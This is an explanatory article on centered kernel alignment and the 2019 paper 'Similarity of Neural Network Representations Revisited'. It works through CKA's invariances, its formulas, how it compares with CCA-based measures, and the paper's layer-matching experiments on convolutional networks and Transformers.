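# Centered kernel alignment and the 2019 paper "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"

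## What is being compared, and which differences should a similarity measure ignore?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two neural networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied CKA to comparing network layers. Two image classifiers can agree on nearly every photograph and still represent the photographs differently in their internal layers, so comparing their outputs doesn't show how similar those layers are.

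The paper opens with three questions. Do networks with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights? Do the layers of one architecture correspond to layers of another? How similar are the representations that the same architecture learns from different datasets?

The four authors, Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton, all worked at Google Brain, which was then Google's deep-learning group. Kornblith came from neuroscience. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT and several papers on recordings from single neurons. He has worked at the AI company Anthropic since September 2023. *Simon Kornblith*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, describes him as leading an Anthropic team that develops architectures and algorithms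 for the language model Claude.

### A layer as a table of numbers

When a network processes n photographs, each of the p neurons in a given layer produces one number per photograph, called its activation. These numbers form an n × p matrix X, with one row per photograph and one column per neuron, which is the layer's representation of those photographs. Another layer, perhaps in another network and with a different number of neurons, gives a matrix Y for the same photographs in the same order. A similarity index is a rule s(X, Y) that turns the two matrices into one number.

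Kornblith and colleagues first center each column by subtracting the neuron's average activation over the n examples. Suppose two neurons respond to three images with (1, 4), (2, 4) and (6, 1). Both neurons average 3, so the centered rows are (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (3, −2). Centering preserves how each neuron's activation varies from image to image but removes its constant offset, which the next layer could cancel with its own constant term.

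Subtracting Y from X entry by entry would be meaningless, because neuron 17 in one network does not correspond to neuron 17 in another. The order of neurons is arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing connections does not change what the network computes. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to match neurons across networks one-to-one, then one-to-many, then many-to-many. They found that some features recurred across networks, while some rarer ones did not.

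*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared the spaces that whole layers span. Its method builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the most correlated pairs of directions in two representations. In a toy regression task, the most active neurons of two networks looked unrelated, but the best-aligned directions, each a weighted sum of neurons, were almost identical. The paper also compared two separately trained copies of a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image), using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their first and last layers were similar, but their middle layers differed.

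In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) counted two groups of neurons as matching if weighted sums of either group could reproduce every neuron in the other to within a set error. They measured the share of a layer's neurons that belonged to any match. This share was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input or output sometimes scored higher, which they attributed to the shared input data and task. They ended by asking whether the networks had learned different things or the measure was a bad one.

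Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the measures were at fault. They took it as an intuitive requirement that a measure should rate networks as similar if they differ only in their random initialization. This assumption is reasonable for networks that perform equally well, but no experiment in the paper establishes it independently of a similarity index. Their case against the older measures therefore depends heavily on which differences between two tables should count.

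### Three invariances

An index is invariant to a change if making the change leaves the score the same. Three kinds of change matter here.

- **Orthogonal transformation** rotates, reflects or reorders the neuron axes. Swapping two columns is an example. So is the rotation that takes activations of (3, 4) to (5, 0). Distances between examples stay as they were. An invariant index satisfies s(X, Y) = s(XU, YV) for all matrices U and V with UᵀU = I and VᵀV = I.
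- **Isotropic scaling** multiplies every activation by the same positive number, for instance by 10. All distances grow tenfold and their ratios stay fixed. Here s(X, Y) = s(αX, βY) for all positive α and β.
- **Invertible linear transformation** is any linear change of the axes that another linear change can undo. It includes the two above, and also unequal stretching, such as multiplying one neuron by 100 and leaving the rest alone. Two examples that were close can end up far apart. Here s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for all invertible A and B.

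Raghu and colleagues wanted the broadest of these, and a simple argument supports them. The next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its constant terms and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, the product is XA·A⁻¹W = XW, so the output is the same for every input. For example, doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the next layer's output. Wang and colleagues reasoned the same way when they chose to compare the spaces that neurons span, since two groups spanning the same space can deliver the same information to the next layer. By this reasoning, a similarity index should ignore differences that don't affect the network's output.

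### With too few examples, everything matches

The first of Kornblith and colleagues' two replies is a theorem. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, meaning that their n rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. If a similarity measure s is invariant to invertible linear transformation of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

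The smallest interesting case has two examples and two neurons. Let X be the identity matrix, so that the first example activates only the first neuron and the second example only the second. Let Y be any invertible 2 × 2 matrix. Since XY = Y, Y is an invertible linear transformation of X, and an index that is invariant to such transformations has to treat X and Y as the same.

The general proof finds such a transformation for any X and Y that meet the conditions:

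1. If p is larger than n, add p − n rows below X, perpendicular to the existing rows and independent of one another. The enlarged matrix X′ is square and invertible.
2. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
3. Set A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible.
4. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
5. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Setting Z = X in the theorem gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X), so Y scores as similar to X as X does to itself, whatever Y contains.

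Centering lowers the threshold to n − 1 neurons. The entries of each centered column sum to zero, so n rows can have rank at most n − 1, and the same argument applies once both centered matrices reach that rank. The three-image example above meets this condition. In its centered table, (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (3, −2), the first two images are close together and the third is far away. Multiplying this table by the invertible matrix with rows (−5, 3) and (−7, 4) gives (3, −2), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1). Now the second and third images are close together and the first is far away. The two layers group the images differently, but no linearly invariant index can distinguish them.

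Some real layers are this wide. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks, the first layer applies 96 filters at each of 32 × 32 image positions. If each filter at each position counts as a neuron, the layer has 98,304 neurons, but the training set has only 50,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues call it "somewhat unnatural" that a similarity index could need more examples than the network was trained on.

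The theorem does not apply when there are far more examples than neurons, so a defender of linear invariance could suggest collecting more examples. But adding examples reduces the problem only gradually. With 1,000 examples and two layers of 900 linearly independent neurons each, the spaces that the layers span must share at least 800 dimensions, whatever the networks have learned.

### Scale and training

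The second reply is that gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the error, is sensitive to the scale of directions in activation space. This would hold even with unlimited data. The relevant directions are the principal components, ranked by how much of the variance across examples each accounts for.

The effect is easiest to see for a single linear layer trained with squared error. Each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error along a principal component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the inputs along that component. With η = 0.5 and two components with variances 1 and 0.01, about 0.1% of the error remains along the large component after ten steps, and 95% remains along the small one. Stretching the small component tenfold raises its variance to 1, and the layer then learns both equally fast.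 Suitable weights could cancel the stretch exactly, but the stretch still affects which weights the layer reaches in the time available. Kornblith and colleagues add that the solution, not just the speed, depends on input scale when training stops early or when the model has more parameters than it needs, and that similar results hold for nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" also argues that scale is consistent from one network to the next. It colours each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the first two principal components of an intermediate layer in one network, then plots the same images on the first two components of the same layer in a network with a different random start. The large components are similar. The plot covers one layer in one pair of networks, so it is more an illustration of the claim than a measurement.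 Distances between examples depend mostly on those large components, and methods that compare images by their distance in a network's activations, such as style transfer, work well. A linearly invariant index ignores this information about scale, so it gives two networks that agree only in their large components the same score as two that agree only in their small ones.

This shows that training depends on scale, but not that the finished network's function does. The original argument for linear invariance still holds for the finished network, because X with weights W computes the same thing as XA with weights A⁻¹W. After training, a direction's influence on the next layer is its size times the weight on it, so a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 100 moves the next neuron as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1.

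Agreement in the large components could therefore reflect something minor. *Representation biases* (2025) raises this possibility for alignment between systems in general: they may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every system's representation whether or not the computation relies on them. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading, that convergence reflects real constraints on what learning systems can arrive at. An experiment by Raghu and colleagues gives this reading some support. They projected a 512-neuron layer onto the 25 directions their method ranked highest, and the network kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining. But the method had picked those directions for their correlation with a second network, after discarding only the lowest-variance directions, so the result does not show that higher-variance directions matter more to the computation.

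Sensitivity to scale also has a drawback. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA reacts to duplicated neurons. Adding an exact copy of a neuron doubles its contribution to the dot product between two examples, just as multiplying its activations by √2 would. The next layer can split its weight between the two copies and compute the same output, but the CKA score changes. The argument from training therefore supports using CKA to describe the geometry that training tends to produce, but gives weaker support for treating the score as evidence about what networks compute.

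### Why still ignore rotations and overall scale?

A similarity measure must ignore the order of neurons, which is arbitrary. Reordering is one kind of orthogonal transformation, and Kornblith and colleagues go further and ignore all rotations. In the linear example, rotating the inputs, unlike stretching them unequally, leaves every variance λ unchanged, so the errors shrink at the same rates. In deeper networks whose initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussian draws, inserting a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories the same. An index that ignores only rotations can also still distinguish representations when there are more neurons than examples.

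The paper says little about overall scale except that one expects a similarity index to ignore it. The linear example provides a reason, since multiplying all activations by α there has the same effect on learning as multiplying the step size by α². The experimenter chooses the step size, so only the relative sizes of directions are informative about the representation.

An index that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of each individual neuron also ignores every invertible linear transformation, so it has the problem the theorem describes. By the singular value decomposition, any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection, and the index ignores each of these steps.

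Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, argue that ignoring rotations overlooks the nonlinear function in each layer, which acts on neurons one at a time. The common function ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later weights can recover (1, 0) from that. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, showed that the only linear changes that can pass through ReLU and still be undone afterwards are reorderings combined with positive scaling of individual neurons. By that standard, CKA should not ignore rotations, and it should ignore unequal scaling, which currently affects it.

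Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer's values before the ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell significantly more after random rotations than after random reorderings with rescaling.

The two sides are partly considering rotations at different points in the network. The 2019 argument applies to rotations after the ReLU, which are harmless because the next layer's weights can undo them. A rotation before the ReLU changes what the layer can compute, so whether training favours particular axes is an empirical question. Khosla and Williams found that it does. When they matched neurons between separately trained image networks, the match got worse the further they rotated one network's axes, even across different architectures and training sets.

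The effect seems to be small in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with 627 sentences, pairing each neuron with its best-correlated counterpart in another model. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in every pair of models, so the axes are not arbitrary, and a rotation-invariant index misses some real structure. But most of the agreement between neurons remained after the rotation, and some other rotation could align the models much better than the original axes did.

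## How is CKA calculated, and how does it differ from measures based on canonical correlation?

Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y describe the same photograph, but the neurons in the two networks have no natural pairing. CKA measures how similar every two examples are within each network, then uses the matching rows to measure how well the two sets of similarities agree. CCA and linear regression instead relate the neurons of one network directly to those of the other.

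### From two tables to one score

In the three-image example used earlier, the first layer's centered rows are (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (3, −2). The second layer's are (3, −2), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), which are the same three points assigned to different images.

1. Within each layer, take the dot product of every pair of rows. A positive value means that two images lie on the same side of the layer's average, and a negative value means that they lie on opposite sides. The first layer's kernel matrix K = XXᵀ has rows (5, 3, −8), (3, 2, −5) and (−8, −5, 13). The second layer's, L = YYᵀ, has rows (13, −8, −5), (−8, 5, 3) and (−5, 3, 2). Both are 3 × 3 because there are three images, so the two layers could have different numbers of neurons.
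2. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. The total is 103.
3. Do the same for K with itself and for L with itself. Both totals are 394. Divide 103 by the square root of 394 × 394, which gives a CKA of about 0.26.

CCA gives these two layers a perfect score, because an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other.

Step 2 has a shortcut, which Kornblith and colleagues present as their first equation:

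⟨vec(XXᵀ), vec(YYᵀ)⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here vec lays a matrix out as one long list, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second equality holds because a trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, which turns the product into YᵀX times its own transpose. The matrix YᵀX contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, taken across the examples. In the three-image case these are −7, 3, 6 and −3, and their squares add up to 103 again. Comparing similarities between examples therefore gives the same total as comparing neurons, and linear CKA has a compact formula:

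CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The shortcut greatly reduces computation when examples outnumber neurons. With 10,000 images and 192 neurons per layer, a kernel matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has 36,864. Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) runs both versions on random data with 100 examples and 10 features and gets 0.55761 each time.

### HSIC and normalization

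The total from step 2, divided by (n − 1)², is an estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For dot products, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y. The general formula, for any way of measuring similarity between examples, is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Multiplying a kernel matrix by H on both sides makes its rows and columns average zero. With dot products this changes nothing if the activations already have zero means, but other kernels need it.

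*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton et al., 2005) proposed HSIC as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian one described below, the true HSIC is zero only if the two sets are independent. With dot products, it is zero whenever no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with a neuron in the other, even if the layers are dependent. For example, if one neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another outputs its square, the second depends entirely on the first, but their covariance is zero.

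HSIC does not estimate mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information because invertible transformations, even nonlinear ones, don't change it. In a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers would have the same mutual information, however differently the layers arranged the examples.

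HSIC depends on overall scale: multiplying X by 10 multiplies it by 100. Dividing by the geometric mean of each representation's HSIC with itself removes this dependence and gives CKA:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels. The score cannot be negative, since in the linear case the numerator is a sum of squares, and it cannot exceed 1 because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It equals 1 when one centered kernel matrix is a positive multiple of the other. For linear CKA, this means the two representations differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale.

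### Earlier versions of the formula

The formula is older than its use on network layers. *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, published in the early 2000s by Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, defined the alignment of two kernel matrices as the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as one long vector. They wanted to judge how well a kernel suited a classification task before training a classifier with it, so they built the second matrix from the labels, with +1 for pairs of examples in the same class and −1 for all other pairs.

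That version had no centering, which Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) added in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. In their example, each point is at −1 or +1 on a line, its position determines its label, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The classes are easy to separate, but with equal numbers of points in each class, the uncentered alignment is only 0.71. Centering removes the added constant and raises the alignment to 1. When they tested a range of kernels on five datasets, centered alignment correlated with a kernel's accuracy at 0.94 or above on every dataset, while uncentered alignment correlated at −0.45 on one of them. A network layer can have the same problem, since a neuron with a constant activation of 1 adds 1 to every dot product.

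Kornblith and colleagues replaced the label matrix with a second network's kernel matrix. They note that linear CKA is equivalent to two older statistics. One is the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier (1976) used in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods* to compare two configurations of points representing the same individuals. The other is Tucker's congruence coefficient, best known as a way to compare the results of factor analyses. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948 as "unadjusted correlation", and Ledyard Tucker later popularized it.

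Neuroscientists had also been comparing systems through similarities between examples, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method: a researcher records the response to each of a set of stimuli and tabulates the distances between the responses. Researchers can then use the resulting matrices to compare a brain region with a computer model, or one species with another, without matching individual neurons. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), one well-known version of RSA takes the rank correlation between the entries above the diagonals of the two matrices, whereas CKA takes a cosine between centered matrices. The methods are close enough that *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) applies its results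 on CKA directly to a centered form of RSA.

### The Gaussian kernel and its bandwidth

Dot products are only one way to measure similarity between examples. The paper also uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a Gaussian function of distance:

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The similarity is 1 for two identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between examples grows. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues tried setting σ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance between examples.

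When σ is 0.2 times the median distance, two examples a quarter of the median distance apart have a similarity of 0.46, and two at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.000004, so only near neighbours contribute noticeably to the score. At 0.8, the same pairs have similarities of 0.95 and 0.46, so distant pairs count too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes small-bandwidth CKA as emphasizing local, nonlinear structure over global linear geometry. As σ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA, because the exponential is then close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²) and centering turns the squared distances into a multiple of the dot products.

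The median rule also makes RBF CKA invariant to isotropic scaling. If σ were fixed, multiplying all activations by 10 would increase every distance tenfold and push the similarities towards zero. Under the rule, σ increases tenfold too, so the similarities stay the same. According to a comment in Google's code, there are other ways to set the bandwidth, but "we didn't try them". The linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of the paper's experiments, so it reports linear CKA unless otherwise stated.

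### Canonical correlation and its variants

CCA finds weights for the neurons in each layer so that the two weighted sums, Xw and Yv, have the highest possible correlation across the examples. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and repeats this until it has p₁ correlations, where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer.

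A single matrix decomposition gives the whole series of canonical correlations. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) multiply the covariance between the layers on each side by the inverse square root of the corresponding layer's covariance, then take the singular value decomposition of the result. The multiplications "whiten" the layers, which means they rescale every direction to the same variance. This removes any unequal stretching, so CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformation.

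Researchers usually summarize the correlations by their mean, ρ̄ = Σρᵢ/p₁, or their mean square, R² = Σρᵢ²/p₁, also called Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) includes both. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the mean square is 0.45. For two layers of equal width, the mean square equals the linear CKA of the whitened layers.

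Whitening gives a direction that carries almost no variance the same weight as one that carries most of it. If the low-variance directions are noise, the average canonical correlation will understate how much two networks share. Morcos and colleagues found signs of this when they compared layers during training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had stabilized most by midway through training stayed stable for the rest of it, while the 100 that had stabilized least quickly drifted away. They interpreted the first group as signal and the second as noise.

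In SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues keep only the largest principal components of each layer, enough to explain 99% of the variance, then run CCA on these and report the mean correlation. Deleting the small components makes the calculation more stable, because CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's largest and smallest components differ greatly in size. But stretching some directions more than others can change which components are kept, so the score is invariant to invertible linear transformation only when the same subspace is kept. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron separately. Plain CCA would give a score of 1 when comparing a layer before and after batch normalization, but the SVCCA score was slightly below 1.

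Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but takes a weighted average of their correlations. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction's values across the examples, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ the activations of neuron j. The weight on ρᵢ is αᵢ = Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|, which roughly measures how much of the layer's activity the direction accounts for. When Morcos and colleagues added noise dimensions to synthetic data with a known shared part, the unweighted mean correlation fell, PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA was between the two.

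PWCCA is not invariant even to rotation, because it weights each direction by the sum of the absolute values of its dot products with the neurons. For example, a direction with dot products of 3 and 4 with two neurons has a weight of 7, but rotating the neuron axes can turn these dot products into 5 and 0, which lowers the weight to 5. PWCCA is also asymmetric, because the weights come from only one of the two layers.

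Linear regression is simpler than any of these. It predicts every neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y, and the score is the share of X's total variance that the predictions explain. Stretching Y doesn't affect the score, because the regression weights compensate, but stretching X changes how much each direction contributes to the total variance.

| Measure | Invariant to invertible linear transformation? | To orthogonal transformation? | To isotropic scaling? |
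|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (either summary) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if the same subspace survives | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
| Regression of X on Y | For Y only | Yes | Yes |
| Linear HSIC | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| RBF CKA | No | Yes | Yes, with the median rule |

### The same overlaps with different weights

Writing CCA and linear CKA in terms of principal components shows how closely they are related. Let uᵢ be the positions of the n examples along the i-th principal component of X, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the sum of squares along that component, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. In this notation, the paper's Equations 13 and 14 are:

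R²(CCA) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

CKA and CCA both add up the squared overlap between every component of one layer and every component of the other. CCA weights all overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. Regression falls between them because it weights each overlap by the variance of only one layer's component, λᵢ, and divides by the total Σᵢ λᵢ.

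Four images are enough to show how much the weights matter. Take three vectors that are centered, perpendicular to one another and of length 1:

- u₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½)
- u₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½)
- u₃ = (½, −½, −½, ½)

Three example layers have two neurons each: X = [10u₁, u₂], Y = [10u₁, u₃] and Z = [10u₃, u₂]. The large direction puts images 1 and 2 far from images 3 and 4 in X and Y, but puts images 1 and 4 far from images 2 and 3 in Z. X shares its large direction with Y and its small one with Z.

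In both pairs, X shares one direction with the other layer and the remaining directions are unrelated, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 and mean squared CCA is 0.5. For linear CKA, the denominator is 10,001 in both cases. X and Y share the large direction, which contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 to the numerator, so they score 0.9999. X and Z share the small direction, which contributes 1 × 1 = 1, so they score 0.0001.

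A third comparison isolates the effect of stretching. Shrinking X's first column tenfold gives [u₁, u₂], which spans the same space as X but spreads the images equally in both directions. Its CKA with X is 101/(√10,001 × √2), or about 0.71.

| Measure | X and Y (share the large direction) | X and Z (share the small direction) | X and X with its first column shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean or mean squared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
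| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting X | 0.990 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.71 |

Every measure except plain CCA gives different scores to the first two pairs, so CKA is not the only one that gives priority to large directions. SVCCA does this with a sharp cutoff at 99% of the variance. The large direction carries 100/101 of X's variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops the small one. If the large columns of X and Y were 9.9 times a unit vector instead of 10, that share would fall just below 99%, SVCCA would keep both directions, and its score for X and Y would drop from 1 to 0.5. The CKA score would barely change. In the last column, only CKA falls below 1, because the other measures depend at least partly on which directions a layer spans, regardless of their size.

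Whether 0.71 is a better answer than 1 depends on the earlier argument about scale and training.

### One family of measures

PWCCA and regression have similar scores in the table because their formulas are closely related. Kornblith and colleagues prove that PWCCA becomes linear regression if squares replace the absolute values in its weights and ρᵢ² replaces ρᵢ. The new weight, Σⱼ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩², is the part of X's total sum of squares that lies along the canonical direction hᵢ. Y explains a fraction ρᵢ² of that part. Adding the explained parts and dividing by the total gives the share of X's variance that Y explains, which is the regression score. For X and Y above, the weights are 100 and 1 and the squared correlations are 1 and 0, so the result is 100/101, or 0.990. Squaring also makes the measure invariant to rotation, since rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0), for example, leaves the sum of squares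 unchanged.

A regularized form of CCA called canonical ridge connects all three approaches. It adds a penalty, with strengths κ for X and κ′ for Y, that discourages CCA from putting large weights on neurons to amplify a faint direction. The sum of squared overlaps then has the weights

λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) · μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ′)

With no penalty, both fractions equal 1 and every overlap counts equally, as in CCA. With a very large penalty on both sides, the fractions become proportional to λᵢ and μⱼ, as in linear CKA. With a very large penalty on X and none on Y, the overlaps are weighted by λᵢ alone, as in regression. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* also notes that CKA resembles fully regularized CCA.

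These limits match the weights, but each sum must also be divided by the right quantity to give a score. One divisor gives mean squared CCA and regression, and another gives CKA. With the CKA divisor and equal penalties on X and Y, the score in the four-image example is 0.5 with no penalty, 0.80 at κ = 1 and 0.99 at κ = 10, and it approaches 0.9999 as κ grows.

Kornblith and colleagues advise against using an intermediate setting of canonical ridge for exploratory work because researchers would have to choose the penalties. Choosing them by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the number of examples. Cross-validation would also select the penalties that best map one network onto the other for new data, which is a different goal from measuring similarity. Linear CKA has no such settings, treats both layers alike and needs no matrix decomposition. These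 practical advantages do not establish that variance is the right weight. The paper leaves open whether other weights, or kernels beyond the two it tried, would suit some comparisons better.

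## Can CKA match corresponding layers, and what else did the 2019 experiments find?

Nobody knows in advance how similar two trained networks are, so there is no correct score to check a similarity index against. Kornblith and colleagues proposed an easier check, which uses two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the index should rate the layer in the same position in the other network as the most similar. The index's accuracy is the fraction of layers for which it does this.

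They ran this test on ten copies of Tiny-10, a small convolutional network, which reached an average accuracy of 89.4% on CIFAR-10. Tiny-10 has eight convolutional layers, a pooling layer that averages each filter's activations over all image positions, and an output layer. They left out the output layer, so each match had nine candidates and random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Matching every layer of each network to the nine other networks takes 810 lookups.

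| Index | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

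Linear CKA missed about six of the 810 matches. Linear HSIC, which lacks CKA's normalization, found fewer than a quarter of the matches. A layer with large activations can have a high HSIC with every other layer, so HSIC often matches layers to it incorrectly.

CCA did no better than chance, and its mean correlation did much worse, so the mean correlation must have consistently scored wrong layers higher than the right ones. Differences in layer width probably explain part of this. When each image position is counted separately, Tiny-10's first layer has 16,384 neurons and its third has 8,192. For two layers that span unrelated random directions, the expected mean squared correlation is the number of neurons in the wider layer divided by the number of examples. With the 50,000 training images, the third layer would therefore score about 0.33 by chance against the other network's first layer,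 but only about 0.16 against its own counterpart.

SVCCA should reduce this problem by dropping low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues tried keeping between 50% and 99% of the variance, but no threshold revealed the layer structure.

RBF CKA matched layers about equally well with bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance between examples, but its accuracy fell by almost 19 points at 0.2. In *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, Alvarez proved that the gap between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to 1/σ² as the bandwidth σ grows. How soon they converge depends on the ratio of the largest distance between examples to the median distance. In experiments with small fully connected networks on 12 datasets, the two kernels gave nearly the same score once σ, in units of the median distance, exceeded this ratio. When σ was a quarter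 of the median distance or less, the scores differed by more than 20% on several classification datasets. The ratio can't be below 1, so all three of the 2019 bandwidths were in the range where the kernels can disagree. The kernels' close agreement at 0.4 and 0.8 is therefore a finding about the networks tested in 2019, and may not hold for others.

### The Transformer test

In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and got quite different results. They trained ten models to translate English into German and compared their encoders, the parts that read the English sentence, on 75,804 tokens, or word pieces, from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between self-attention (which mixes information between words) and a feed-forward network (which processes each word separately). With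 12 sublayers to choose from, a random match would be correct 8.3% of the time.

Each sublayer performs four operations in order, and the authors took representations after each one:

1. Layer normalization standardizes each token's activations.
2. A scaling step multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor.
3. The self-attention or feed-forward network does the main computation.
4. A residual connection adds the sublayer's original input back to the result.

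| Index | After normalization (%) | After scaling (%) | After attention or feed-forward (%) | After residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF CKA, 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| CCA, mean squared | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| RBF CKA, 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
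| RBF CKA, 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

Every index does far better than chance, and "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" counts them all as passing. Linear CKA beats mean squared CCA only after the scaling step. Linear CKA ranks seventh out of ten when results are averaged over the four points, scoring 83%, compared with 92% for mean squared CCA and 94% for RBF CKA at 0.4.

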